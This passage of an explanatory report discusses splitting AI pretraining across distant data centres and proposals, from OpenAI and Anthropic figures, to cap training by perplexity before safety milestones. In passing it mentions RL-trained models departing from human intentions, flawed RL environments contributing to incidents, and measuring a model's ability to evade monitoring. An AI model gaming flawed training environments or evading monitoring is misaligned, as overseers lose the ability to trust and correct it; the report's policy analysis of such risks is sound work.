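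With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in Epoch AI's design would communicate once every 40 minutes. An exchange could take two minutes without adding more than 5% to the run's length, so about 10 terabits per second would be enough, instead of 6 petabits. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and with 23 sites the loss would probably exceed the factor of 1.5 in compute that Epoch AI estimated for eight. On a 10-gigawatt run, that loss would cost far more than the extra fiber. DiLoCo makes more sense for developers that can't lay their own cables.

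Companies have already taken smaller steps toward multi-site pretraining. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has said it wants to connect its large AI data centers in different regions for training.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first and to split pretraining only when they can't get enough power in one place. A long network can fail in more places, and building it requires permits in many jurisdictions. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication. The same reasons count against dispersing RL, although its demands on the network are much lower. A company could also do all its RL at any multi-gigawatt campus it builds for pretraining.

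### Limits based on perplexity

Policy could push compute the other way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist that accompanied the company's loss data, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the general idea, calling for agreed limits on how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

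Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarizes the drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL. A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Developers could also make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

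Kaplan's last objection bears directly on p. Suppose a limit froze pretraining at its current size while RL grew tenfold from an equal share. Then p would fall from 0.50 to 0.09 and c from 0.60 to 0.27 in the table at the start of this section, and nearly three quarters of the compute could run at scattered sites. If Ord is right about RL's returns, developers would stop well before a tenfold increase, but with pretraining frozen they would have few other uses for their training compute.

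In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would remain under such a limit. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as at the open-model frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed laboratories are similar, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they are, especially if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

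It may also be hard to set one limit for several companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if a model used 30% more tokens but predicted the whole text equally well, its loss per token would be 0.54 instead of 0.70. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also worry that companies could game a cap. They conclude that a simple cap would be good but weaker than other proposals, and could be one part of a better system.

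Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would cover gains from both RL and pretraining, so developers would have less reason to move compute from one to the other.
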